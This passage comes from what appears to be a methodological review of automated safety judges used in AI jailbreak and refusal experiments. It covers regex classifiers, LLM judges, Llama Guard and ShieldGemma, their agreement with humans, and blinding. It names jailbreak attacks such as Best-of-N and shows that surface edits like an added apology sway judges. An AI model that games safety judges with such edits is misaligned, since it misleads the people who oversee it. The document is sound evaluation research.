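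More likely, the two values describe different sets of responses. Report 145 gives its sample size as 13,676, but its counts by task add up to only 1,549. That is the size of the baseline run (three models times 518 prompts) minus five unclear labels, and the weighted average of the agreement rates by task is exactly the overall 75.4% that Report 145 prints beside its κ. Alternatively, one program may have counted some labels, such as partial refusal, as "safe" while the other counted them as "unsafe".

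### Judges that almost always answer "refused"

The very low κ between the regex and Llama 3.1 needs a different explanation, because Gemma labelled nearly the same responses. Kadadekar's explanation is that the regex labels every AdvBench item unsafe because the request contains harmful keywords. But according to the same report, the regex searches only the response, and it labelled only 29 of the 94 AdvBench responses unsafe.

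Llama's labels better explain the low κ. The three refusal tasks contain 7,660 responses, and Llama used "compliance" only 12 times in the whole study. It used "partial refusal" 738 times and labelled nearly everything else a full refusal. In the baseline run of Report 145, the regex found no refusal in a third of the responses to the same kinds of prompt. κ can't be high when one labeller hardly uses a label that the other uses a third of the time.

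Llama is also the outlier in raw agreement. The three pairwise agreement rates imply that the regex matched Gemma in at least 92% of the cases where Gemma and Llama disagreed.

The judge in *Technical Report 138 v2*, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, seems to have had the same tendency. The study compared it with a regex only on refusal tasks, so questions about bias can't have lowered the agreement, yet κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. The prompts were harder than usual because the researchers had selected many close to the line between refusal and compliance. But the refusal rates and agreement figures for three of the sets are detailed enough to estimate how many non-refusals the judge found.

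| Responses from | Number | Raw agreement | κ | Not refused, by regex | Not refused, by judge (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncompressed models | 165 | 66.1% | 0.10 | 61 | 5 |
| models compressed to 8 bits | 495 | 92.7% | 0.23 | 42 | 6 |
| models compressed to 2 bits | 495 | 55.8% | 0.04 | 228 | about 10 |

Compression here means storing each of the model's internal numbers in fewer bits. *Technical Report 138 v2* attributes the low κ in the 8-bit set to the imbalance between the labels, which is correct but incomplete. κ was even lower in the 2-bit set, although the regex split those responses almost evenly, because the judge labeled about 98% of them refusals.

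This difference would change the study's conclusion about compression from a large drop in safety to almost no effect. Going from 8 bits to 2 bits cut the refusal rate from 92% to 54% as measured by the regex, but only from 99% to about 98% as implied for the judge. Heavy compression can also garble a model's output, and a regex counts garbled text as compliance by default, so neither result can be trusted without human labels.

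### Whether there is a typical value

These comparisons don't establish a typical κ between a regex classifier and a language-model judge. The values range from 0.00 to 0.78, and all come from one series of reports on the same three small models. The κ of 0.43 in Report 145, which Kadadekar calls "moderate", applies to one judge on one mixture of tasks. The same two labellers would have had a higher κ with more AdvBench prompts in the mixture and a lower one with more BBQ questions.

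With Gemma, a judge that used all its labels, κ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on openly harmful requests and 0.45 to 0.6 on the other two refusal tasks. Large current models word their refusals differently from the small models tested, so these ranges may not apply to them. The series doesn't yet include a test of a stronger judge on the full set. The later *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* still relies on the regex, Gemma and Llama, and lists GPT-4o and Claude as deferred.

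### Types of disagreement

**Refusals without a stock phrase.** The 94 AdvBench responses are the best evidence of which way GPT-4o and the regex disagree. They differed on eight responses, and the counts show that GPT-4o found a refusal in all eight and the regex found none. We would expect this when a model declines in words that the regex's list lacks. In Report 145, Kadadekar writes in the methods section that the regex misses softened refusals, but in the results section that it overcounts them. The eight cases fit the methods section, although they are few and GPT-4o may have misjudged some.

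Almost all the disagreements with Qwen in the table above are in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence, because a judge that calls nearly everything a refusal will disagree with the regex in that direction whether or not the regex has missed anything.

**Curly apostrophes.** Some missed refusals do contain a stock phrase. The regex in *Technical Report 138 v2* originally missed such phrases when the apostrophe was curly. The report had found 49 cases in which a response's safety label changed with the serving conditions. Correcting the regex removed five of these, all from a single AdvBench prompt and all previously counted as changes toward unsafe. The share of changes toward unsafe fell from 63% to 59%. A language-model judge would probably have read both kinds of apostrophe correctly.

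**Disclaimers before compliance.** In the opposite error, a response contains a stock phrase or warning but still answers, so the regex labels it a refusal and the judge doesn't. In the data above, this happened in none of the 94 AdvBench responses, and the reconstructed counts for Qwen allow for about one case. But it was the regex's main error in Campbell and colleagues' study of cybersecurity questions. That regex had loose patterns, but the prompts probably also explain much of the difference. A legitimate question about a risky subject invites a full answer with a warning, while small models given an openly harmful request may simply answer or decline.

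A regex classifier assigns one of two labels, but the judges in Report 148 could also answer "partial refusal". To measure agreement, partial refusals have to be counted as either safe or unsafe, and that choice can change κ more than switching judges does. GPT-4o labelled 75 of the 94 responses full refusals, 12 partial refusals and 6 compliance. Kadadekar's agreement tables treat 73 as safe, so partial refusals seem to have been counted as unsafe. If they had been counted as safe, the regex would have disagreed with GPT-4o on more than 20 responses instead of 8, and κ would have been about 0.3 instead of 0.78.

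**Tasks that are not about refusal.** BBQ and TruthfulQA account for 44% of the responses in Report 148. A model can answer either kind of question safely without refusing, so searching for "I can't help" wouldn't show whether an answer is safe. The earlier reports in the series score these tasks with two other rule-based programs. One compares a BBQ answer with the answer choices, including the stereotyped one, and the other compares a TruthfulQA answer with lists of correct and incorrect answers. The row marked "regex" in the pooled results therefore combines three programs, and its κ of 0.36 doesn't measure how well a regex detects refusals.

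These tasks were also hard for the judges. On BBQ and TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 returned 880 of its 907 unclear labels. The judges may also have had different information. Gemma's labels came from the original experiment, where its prompt included TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, while the prompt described in Report 148 contains only the request and the response. Kadadekar presents the prompts as identical and attributes all disagreement between the judges to the models, which may not be justified for these tasks.

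### Negative κ with specialist classifiers

Report 148 also tested two specialist classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3, on all the tasks except TruthfulQA. Their κ with the generalist judges was below zero in every case.

| | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Regex | −0.03 | 0.19 |

Kadadekar concludes that the two groups answer "orthogonal" questions. The generalist judges decide whether the response is a refusal, and the specialist classifiers decide whether the whole exchange, including the request, is harmful. If a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, the first group should answer "safe", and the second may answer "unsafe" because of the request.

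The two groups were probably answering different questions, but that alone doesn't explain the negative κ values. If their labels were orthogonal, or unrelated, κ would be about zero. Because κ was negative, something must have linked one group's "unsafe" labels to the other's "safe" labels.

Pooling the tasks is a plausible link. Suppose a specialist classifier flags every harmful request, regardless of how the model responds, and never flags a BBQ question. A generalist judge labels 100 responses to each type of prompt and finds that the model refused 80 of the harmful requests and gave biased answers to 40 of the BBQ questions.

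| | Specialist | Generalist: safe | Generalist: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | all unsafe | 80 | 20 |
| 100 BBQ questions | all safe | 60 | 40 |

Within each task, κ is exactly zero because the specialist gives every response the same label. Over all 200 responses, the two agree on 80, or 40%, when chance agreement is 50%, so κ is −0.20. It is negative because the generalist gives more "safe" labels in the task with the harmful requests than in the other task.

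The published data fit this explanation. On the 94 AdvBench responses, where there is only one task, GPT-4o's κ with the specialist classifiers was close to zero (−0.01 with Llama Guard and −0.06 with ShieldGemma). Llama Guard labelled 91 of the 94 exchanges unsafe, although GPT-4o counted 73 of them as refusals, so the classifier seems to have reacted mainly to the request.

The positive κ between the regex and Llama Guard is also consistent with this explanation. In the baseline run of Report 145, the rule-based scorers labelled 33% of the responses to harmful requests unsafe, but only 13% of the BBQ answers. This pattern is the reverse of the hypothetical generalist's above, so pooling the tasks raises κ. Separate κ values for each task on the full set would settle the question, but Report 148 doesn't include them for these pairs.

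Kadadekar takes the κ of 0.21 between ShieldGemma and Llama Guard as evidence that both measure the same thing consistently. Pooling the tasks weakens this argument too. Two classifiers that both flag harmful requests more often than BBQ questions will have a positive κ even if they agree only by chance within each task. On the 94 AdvBench responses, their κ works out to only 0.04. They also had very different thresholds, since Llama Guard flagged 55% of all exchanges and ShieldGemma 16%.

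Another problem is that Kadadekar gave both classifiers the prompt written for the generalist judges instead of the conversation format they were trained on. They often returned their usual answers ("yes" or "no" for ShieldGemma, "safe" or "unsafe" for Llama Guard) rather than the labels the prompt specified. The software counted ShieldGemma's "yes" as "harmful". In a short trial before the main run, ShieldGemma answered "yes" to responses that Gemma had labelled full refusals. Because the prompt was about refusal, "yes" could have meant that the response was a refusal, in which case the software recorded an agreement as a disagreement. Kadadekar acknowledges that using the native format would change the values and proposes a rerun.

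Other studies have found positive agreement. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, compares three automatic safety judges. Llama Guard and WildGuard, another specialist classifier, had a κ of 0.66, and the other two pairs had 0.47 and 0.48. The study also labeled each answer for accuracy, and those labels had a κ of 0.67 with WildGuard's safety labels, slightly higher than the κ between any two safety judges. Accuracy and safety labels can agree strongly, even though they measure different things, when the same responses tend to do well or badly on both.

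*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 and two much larger generalist models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, as judges. It calculates κ for each pair of judges on 200 items per scenario and adds a warning to a scenario's results if the mean is below 0.6. The mean can hide disagreement between the generalists and the specialist. If the two generalists had a κ of 0.90 with each other but only 0.45 each with Llama Guard, the mean would be exactly 0.60 and the results would carry no warning.

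## Comparisons with human labels

Two automatic labellers can reach a high κ by making the same mistakes, and when κ is low, either could be wrong. Researchers therefore label a sample of the responses by hand and compare the judge's labels with their own. Published agreement ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance, depending mostly on the labelling task and how the researchers chose the responses.

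### Refusal labels

People agree closely on whether a response delivered what the user asked for. In the study by Li and colleagues, two authors separately sorted 100 responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and agreed on all 100. They were well practised, since the team had run three pilot rounds and revised its definitions after each. Their judge, GPT-5.5, matched the final human labels on 95 responses (κ = 0.86). In a sample this small, 95 matches are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

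*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied whether models help users get round unjust or absurd rules. Its judge, GPT-5.4, sorted each response into "helps", "deflects" or "hard refusal" without knowing which model had written it. Two reviewers checked 200 responses. The judge's κ was 0.89 with one reviewer and 0.93 with the other, and the reviewers' κ with each other was 0.88. The paper describes the 200 items as "case-evaluation pairs", which may mean the reviewers could see the judge's answer. If so, all three values are probably too high.

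Agreement drops when the label set includes partial or redirected answers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares automated labels with one human rater's labels on 105 responses.

| Human label | Responses | Same automated label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 |

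The judge and the human rater agreed on 68.6% of responses (κ = 0.56). The rater labeled two-thirds of the mismatches "safe help". With only one rater, the comparison can't show whether the judge misread those responses or the rater applied the label too freely. But the disagreement would matter far less to a researcher who needed only the refusal rate.

### Harm labels

Scores for harm labels vary much more. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, came with a trained classifier and 596 responses for checking it, each labelled by three people. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used these responses to compare the classifier with three small generalist judges, taking the majority human label as correct. It reports precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall (sensitivity). The published counts imply that the human majority labelled 270 responses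 (45%) harmful, and the last three columns of the table are calculated from that count.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3% |

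A study that used the smallest Qwen model as its judge would have reported an attack success rate of 3%, although people judged 45% of the responses harmful. The model's accuracy was 57%, but labeling every response harmless would have given 55%.

These results are weak evidence about generalist judges as a class. The largest of the three judges has 7 billion parameters. Gao did not tune the prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain some of the misses. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers built the labelled set to validate it.

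*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides better evidence. Mu ran the published prompts of five judging methods on the same newer language model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen that its distributors had altered so that it wouldn't refuse to read harmful text. Any difference between the five methods therefore comes from their instructions and procedures. One of Mu's two test sets, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses by GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, with all explicit refusals removed. Human labelers classified 73 of them as successful attacks. The table covers three of the methods, with sensitivity and specificity calculated from the published scores.

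| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Calling every attack a failure | 77.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the JailbreakBench prompt, the judge gives a single verdict. With StrongREJECT, it first decides whether the response is a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Breaking up the question seems to help a lot, although Mu didn't test the parts of each method separately.

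JADES also came first on the other set, JailbreakQR, with 92.3% accuracy on 400 responses that included refusals. The JADES team created JailbreakQR, so the method's lead on JailMeter-Eva, which a competing team created, is more convincing.

The trained HarmBench classifier scored 88.3% on JailbreakQR, close to its 90.1% in Gao's test. Mu ranks it third on JailMeter-Eva. Yet *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced that set, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% and a precision of 0.53 for "HarmBench" on the same responses. The name may refer to two different tools, because *JailMeter* says the methods it compares run on GPT-4o mini. In that case, its "HarmBench" would be HarmBench's prompt without the trained classifier.

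The research organisation FAR.AI ran the most useful human check for the strongest current models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) labelled 600 jailbreak attempts against Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Two annotators independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a κ of 0.80. The automated system asked GPT-5.4-mini whether each response complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A response counted as a successful attack only if it passed a threshold on all three.

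The system agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, which gives a J of 0.74. Requiring three passes makes this pattern likely, since a low score on any one question is enough to reject a real success. The 89.0% is also somewhat inflated. After the first comparison, the team relabelled every response on which the system and the human had disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels, and settled on a final answer. This could only remove disagreements, because the team didn't recheck responses on which a human and the system had made the same mistake.

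### Keyword matching against reference labels

Early jailbreak studies used a keyword rule that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless to an attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", in Gao's summary, meaning that the model didn't refuse but said little of substance. By then benchmark developers were releasing labelled responses for testing judges. JailbreakBench's set of 300 examples became a common choice, according to *Know Thy Judge* (2025).

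In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested the old rule on 42,899 responses from four newer models (GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The rule counted a response as harmful if it lacked a refusal phrase at the start. It caught 96.3% of the responses that the reference labels marked as harmful, but it flagged 74.9% of all responses, and only 6.2% of those were harmful by the reference labels. Its J works out to about 0.2. An experimenter relying on the rule would have reported a 75% attack success rate when the reference rate was about 5%.

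It is unclear whether the reference labels describe prompts or responses. Jeon and colleagues took them from the benchmarks JailbreakBench and AILuminate and state that they describe the prompts, not the responses. If so, a model's refusal of a harmful prompt would count as harmful. But elsewhere they call the labels "human-adjudicated annotations". The share of responses labeled harmful is also hard to reconcile with labels based on prompts. JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests alone make up 7% of the 1,400 source prompts, so such labels should have marked more than 5% of the responses as harmful.

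The share of responses flagged doesn't depend on those labels. Three-quarters of the responses opened without any phrase on the list, even though the researchers had applied multi-turn attacks to most of the prompts. Some of these presumably complied, but most were probably safe answers or refusals worded differently. The regex in Campbell and colleagues' cybersecurity study did much better, with a J of 0.66, but it searched for looser patterns, and the study used a different mix of prompts.

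### Why harm is harder to label than refusal

A reader can usually identify a refusal from the request and the response alone. To judge whether a response is harmful, the reader also has to decide how much dangerous detail is too much, and sometimes needs to know enough chemistry or biology to recognise dangerous detail.

Researchers set that threshold differently. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and the model explains in general terms how such emails deceive people and adds warnings, but doesn't write the email.

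| Study | Rule for such a response | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | partial compliance with caveats counts as harmful | harmful |
| JailbreakQR, as Mu uses it | a partly successful attack counts as a success | harmful |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | a generic or hedged answer counts as a failed attack | harmless |
| *JailMeter* | a success must give a complete answer | harmless |

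A judge that applied one of these rules perfectly would make many mistakes under another, so its score against human labels also depends on how well its prompt matches the raters' instructions.

Studies often simplify the raters' task by leaving out the part that needs expertise. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) judged whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Timm and colleagues used experienced red-teamers (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) who were not subject specialists. The study asked whether a technical answer was specific enough for an expert to check, but did not have experts check it. Even so, the share of successful attacks that the automated system missed varied by subject, from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology.

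*Blind Refusal* reports a κ for the judge of about 0.9 on the type of response but only 0.50 to 0.56 on a label called "independent harm". That label records whether a refusal mentions some danger apart from the breaking of the rule, such as injury from disabling a safety device. It doesn't record whether the response was harmful, so these values don't show how much lower agreement is on harmfulness than on the type of response. The κ was similar (0.51 and 0.59) for a third label, which records whether the model considered that the rule might be unjust. The judge applied the independent harm and injustice labels too often, but when it didn't apply them, the reviewers' consensus matched its decision 100% of the time for independent harm and 96% for injustice.

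Judges do worse on questions that call for interpretation. Li and colleagues also found this with GPT-5.5, whose κ with the human labels was 0.86 for compliance but 0.59 for whether a refusal implied that some other action would be morally better.

Human raters can also agree almost as well on harm as on refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) had two raters label 300 responses from models of about 7 billion parameters, without knowing which model or condition had produced each one. Their κ was 0.82 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.80 on whether it gave meaningful help with the harmful request. The two values are probably close because these models either answered or declined, with few responses in between. As developers train models to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, human agreement on harm may well fall.

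### How human disagreement limits the test

If two careful people give different labels to the same response, a judge can't match both. In the simplest case described earlier, with balanced labels and independent, symmetric errors, the κ between two raters is J1·J2. If two equally accurate raters have a κ of 0.80, each has a J of √0.80, or about 0.89. A perfect judge, with a J of 1, would therefore have a κ of about 0.89 with either of them.

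| κ between two raters | Perfect judge's κ with one rater | Perfect judge's κ with the majority of three such raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The limit is therefore the square root of the human κ, although researchers sometimes treat the human κ itself as the ceiling. This limit also explains how the judge in *Blind Refusal* could agree with each reviewer slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other. The formula is only a rough guide for that study because it had three categories, but a judge at least as consistent as the reviewers would produce this pattern.

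A majority vote raises the limit because it removes many individual slips, but it can't remove mistakes that the raters share. Two coders who wrote the definitions together, like those in Li and colleagues' study, may agree perfectly and still label some responses in ways other readers would reject.

Some researchers discard the responses on which raters disagree, which makes the judge look better. Bosco and Srinivasan excluded 34 of their 300 responses because the raters disagreed. On 97 of the rest, their main judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with the two raters 94.8% of the time, with a κ of 0.90. Three other judges had κ values from 0.74 for ShieldGemma to 0.94 for Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model.

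The effect of the exclusion is easy to estimate. When two raters give opposite labels, a judge has to agree with exactly one of them, so its average agreement with a single rater on those responses is 50%. If the 94.8% held for all 266 undisputed responses, putting back the other 34 would lower agreement with a single rater to

(266 × 0.948 + 34 × 0.5) / 300 ≈ 0.90

The judge agreed with the human labels about as often as the two raters agreed with each other, which was 89% of the time. This is a good result, but it gives no reason to think the judge is more reliable than one person.

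Even κ between human raters is hard to interpret when one label is rare. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three expert raters labelled 200 responses, of which only about 5% were refusals. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a response was a refusal 97.3% of the time, but their mean κ was 0.72. A judge with a κ of 0.7 on such a sample could be as good as the experts, but about ten refusals are too few to show whether it is.

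Human error matters most when the effect being measured is small. If each rater is right about 95% of the time, which is roughly what a κ of 0.80 implies on a balanced set, one human label per response isn't enough to reliably distinguish a judge that is right 97% of the time from one that is always right. Researchers could tell the two apart with several raters per response and a large sample, but none of these validation sets has more than three raters per response.

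### The same classifier near 90% and near chance

The most pessimistic result comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five kinds of attack, including plain repeated prompting, with 100 HarmBench requests on four open models: two versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or above as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself, and raters hired through a labelling company labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. When the team reviewed 90 of these raters' assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

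Schwinn and colleagues then tested four safety judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Guessing would be right half the time, and the judges' average accuracy was only between 50% and 60%. For requests sent without an attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma's. The same classifier scored 90.1% in Gao's test and 88.3% in Mu's.

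A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the failure. One judge, JailJudge, gives a numerical score. On Llama's outputs, a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have separated the two groups well. Errors in the human labels are also an unlikely explanation, because if 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still score about 95%.

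The main explanation is probably how Schwinn and colleagues chose responses for labelling. People read only those that another automatic judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The filter saved them a lot of reading, because one attack, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request and most were obvious failures. But it also removed nearly all the responses that were easy to recognise as harmless and kept those that the judge had wrongly flagged. By the published counts, people called only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, so the filtering judge's precision was about 0.22.

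In a made-up example of such a filter, 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful. Judges A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so each flags 490 harmless responses. Both judges flag 300 of the same harmless responses. The researchers label only the responses that A flags, then measure B's accuracy on them, giving equal weight to the harmful and harmless groups.

| Responses | Harmful ones B gets right | Harmless ones B gets right | B's balanced accuracy |
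|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 9,310 of 9,800 (95%) | 92.5% |
| The 670 that A flagged | 170 of 180 (94%) | 190 of 490 (39%) | 67% |

B is the same judge in both rows, but its accuracy falls on the second set because it shares A's mistakes, and A mislabelled almost all of the harmless responses in that set. If the two judges' errors were independent, the filter would barely affect B's score. So the result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is also evidence that safety judges tend to fail on the same responses. The paper tests this directly and finds that each judge did much worse than its own average on responses that all the other judges had mislabelled. This weakens the case for simply combining several judges, which a later section discusses.

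Both kinds of result can therefore be correct, because they apply to different studies. When a researcher measures the refusal rate over a whole set of prompts, many responses are easy to classify, and a good judge can reasonably be expected to be about 90% accurate. The pessimistic figures are closer to the truth when a researcher makes thousands of attempts per request and counts one flagged response as a success, because a single false alarm is then enough to produce an apparent success. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 harmless responses would produce about ten false alarms.

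The paper's title also claims more than the test supports. At least three of the four judges (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard) are specialist classifiers, so the results don't show how a strong generalist judge with a careful prompt would have done. Such a judge might have done considerably better, since the best methods scored above 90% on JailMeter-Eva even without refusals, which are easy to judge. But the researchers who built that set removed only refusals and did not restrict it to responses that had fooled a judge.

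The selection of responses also affects the results of less extreme studies. For the two models that were easier to attack, Timm and colleagues labelled equal numbers of responses that their automated system had flagged and left unflagged. If flagged responses made up less than half of the full experiment, the system missed more than 23.6% of the successful attacks in it, because all the missed successes are among the unflagged responses.

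Even on a fair sample, accuracy can vary with the model or the attack. Schwinn and colleagues found that it varied with both, and also between individual requests. Their 2,746 responses were divided among 20 combinations of model and attack, or about 137 each, so the figure for each combination has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way. The gap between 45% and 58% therefore suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

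Timm and colleagues found less variation. Their system missed 24.7% of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3, so it would have compared the two models fairly well despite undercounting successes on both. In one part of Bosco and Srinivasan's study, the judge overcounted successes instead. The study removed an internal signal for refusal from the model RWKV-6 and, as a control, removed a random signal instead. The judge put the attack success rate under the control at 32.3%, but the human raters found only one success in the 17 control responses they labelled. The sample was small, but the error was large and affected the experiment's baseline.

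## Experiments on what sways a judge, and what blinding prevents

A judge's mistakes distort an experiment most when they affect one condition more than another. Suppose two versions of a model each refuse 800 of 1,000 requests, and the judge's prompt names the version behind each response and describes the second as "safety training removed". Suppose the judge then applies a stricter standard to the second version, labelling its responses "refused" only when the refusal is clearer than it would require from the first.

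| Version named in the judge's prompt | True refusals labelled "refused" | Other responses labelled "refused" | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Original model" | 760 of 800 (95%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 78% |
| "Safety training removed" | 720 of 800 (90%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 73% |

The judge's labels show a drop of five percentage points that doesn't exist. This is differential error, which means the rate of labelling error depends on the condition. The usual accuracy checks would not reveal it, because over all 2,000 responses the labels are 92.5% accurate and their κ with the true labels is 0.78. A larger sample would make the result more misleading, because the false difference would stay at five points while its margin of error shrank.

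Blinding the judge removes any differential error that comes from knowing the condition.

### Evidence from medicine

Clinical trials have the same problem when an assessor decides whether a wound has healed or a patient has improved. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may judge their outcomes more favourably. The most direct test is a trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required personal judgment.

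| Patients | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control | 686 | 563 | −18% |

The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, but about twice as lenient towards the treated patients. Blinded assessors found 95 failures in the treated groups for every 100 they found in the control groups, while unblinded assessors found 75.

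These totals mix trials of different sizes, so the main analysis compares the two kinds of assessor within each trial. It uses the odds ratio, the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which made the treatments look better than they were. The effect varied widely, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

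Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues would have had to reclassify only about 3% of patients to remove the bias from a typical trial. A bias too small to show up in an agreement statistic could therefore produce a wrong answer in a safety experiment designed to detect a change of one or two percentage points.

*Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a later update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, covers 66 trials and 9,451 patients. Its estimate of the ratio is 0.71, a somewhat smaller bias in the same direction.

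The main challenge to the case for blinding comes from the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It compared trials that had blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that had not. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the ratio of the two groups' estimated effects was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), so unblinded trials did not report larger benefits on average. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found the same for side effects, with a ratio of 1.00 over 858 trials.

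The two designs can give different answers because trials with and without blinding also differ in size, quality and other ways that can hide a bias or look like one. Moustgaard and colleagues list this among the possible explanations for their result and advise researchers to keep blinding. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review by Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, gives figures for both designs.

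| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios, unblinded to blinded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Between trials, unadjusted | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

The within-trial result deserves the most weight because both assessors saw the same patients. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as moderate, and the certainty of the adjusted comparison, which comes from a single study, as very low. The bias is probably real for subjective outcomes, but its size is uncertain and it doesn't appear in every trial.

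Blinding can be expensive in medicine, since a trial may need a second team of assessors. For a language-model judge, it usually means leaving a few fields out of a prompt, so even a small chance of bias justifies it. Researchers can also easily copy the within-trial design by running the judge twice on the same responses, once with the condition named and once without, and comparing the labels.

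### Naming the author to a language model

Any text in a language model's prompt can affect its answer. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) asked four models to rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on social, political and health topics. The four models gave similar ratings when the prompt named no author. When the prompt attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, agreement fell in all four models, and the drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

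That experiment concerned opinions, which a judge has more freedom in assessing than whether a response refused a request. A description such as "safety training removed" might therefore have less effect on refusal labels but more on harm labels, which depend on a threshold the judge has to set.

A model acting as judge can sometimes recognise its own writing even when the author's name has been removed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models also favoured their own summaries more strongly. The judge in an experiment that compares several models should therefore come from a different family than any of them.

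### Changing only the surface of a response

Other experiments leave the judge's instructions alone and alter the response in ways that shouldn't affect its safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. The judge had to decide which response in a pair was safer, or call a tie. The study tried five changes:

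- an apology at the start ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), followed by the original response in full
- a false claim that the content came from an authoritative source
- a closing offer of further help
- a longer wording with the same meaning
- a swap in the order of the two responses

In the first test, the judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the correct answer was always a tie. In the second, it compared responses from two models, with all of one model's responses altered. The table gives the results for the apology. The first column of figures is the share of comparisons that the apologising copy won minus the share it lost. The second is the change, in percentage points, in the win rate of the model with altered responses.

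| Judge | Apology added to a copy of the same response | Apology added to all of one model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
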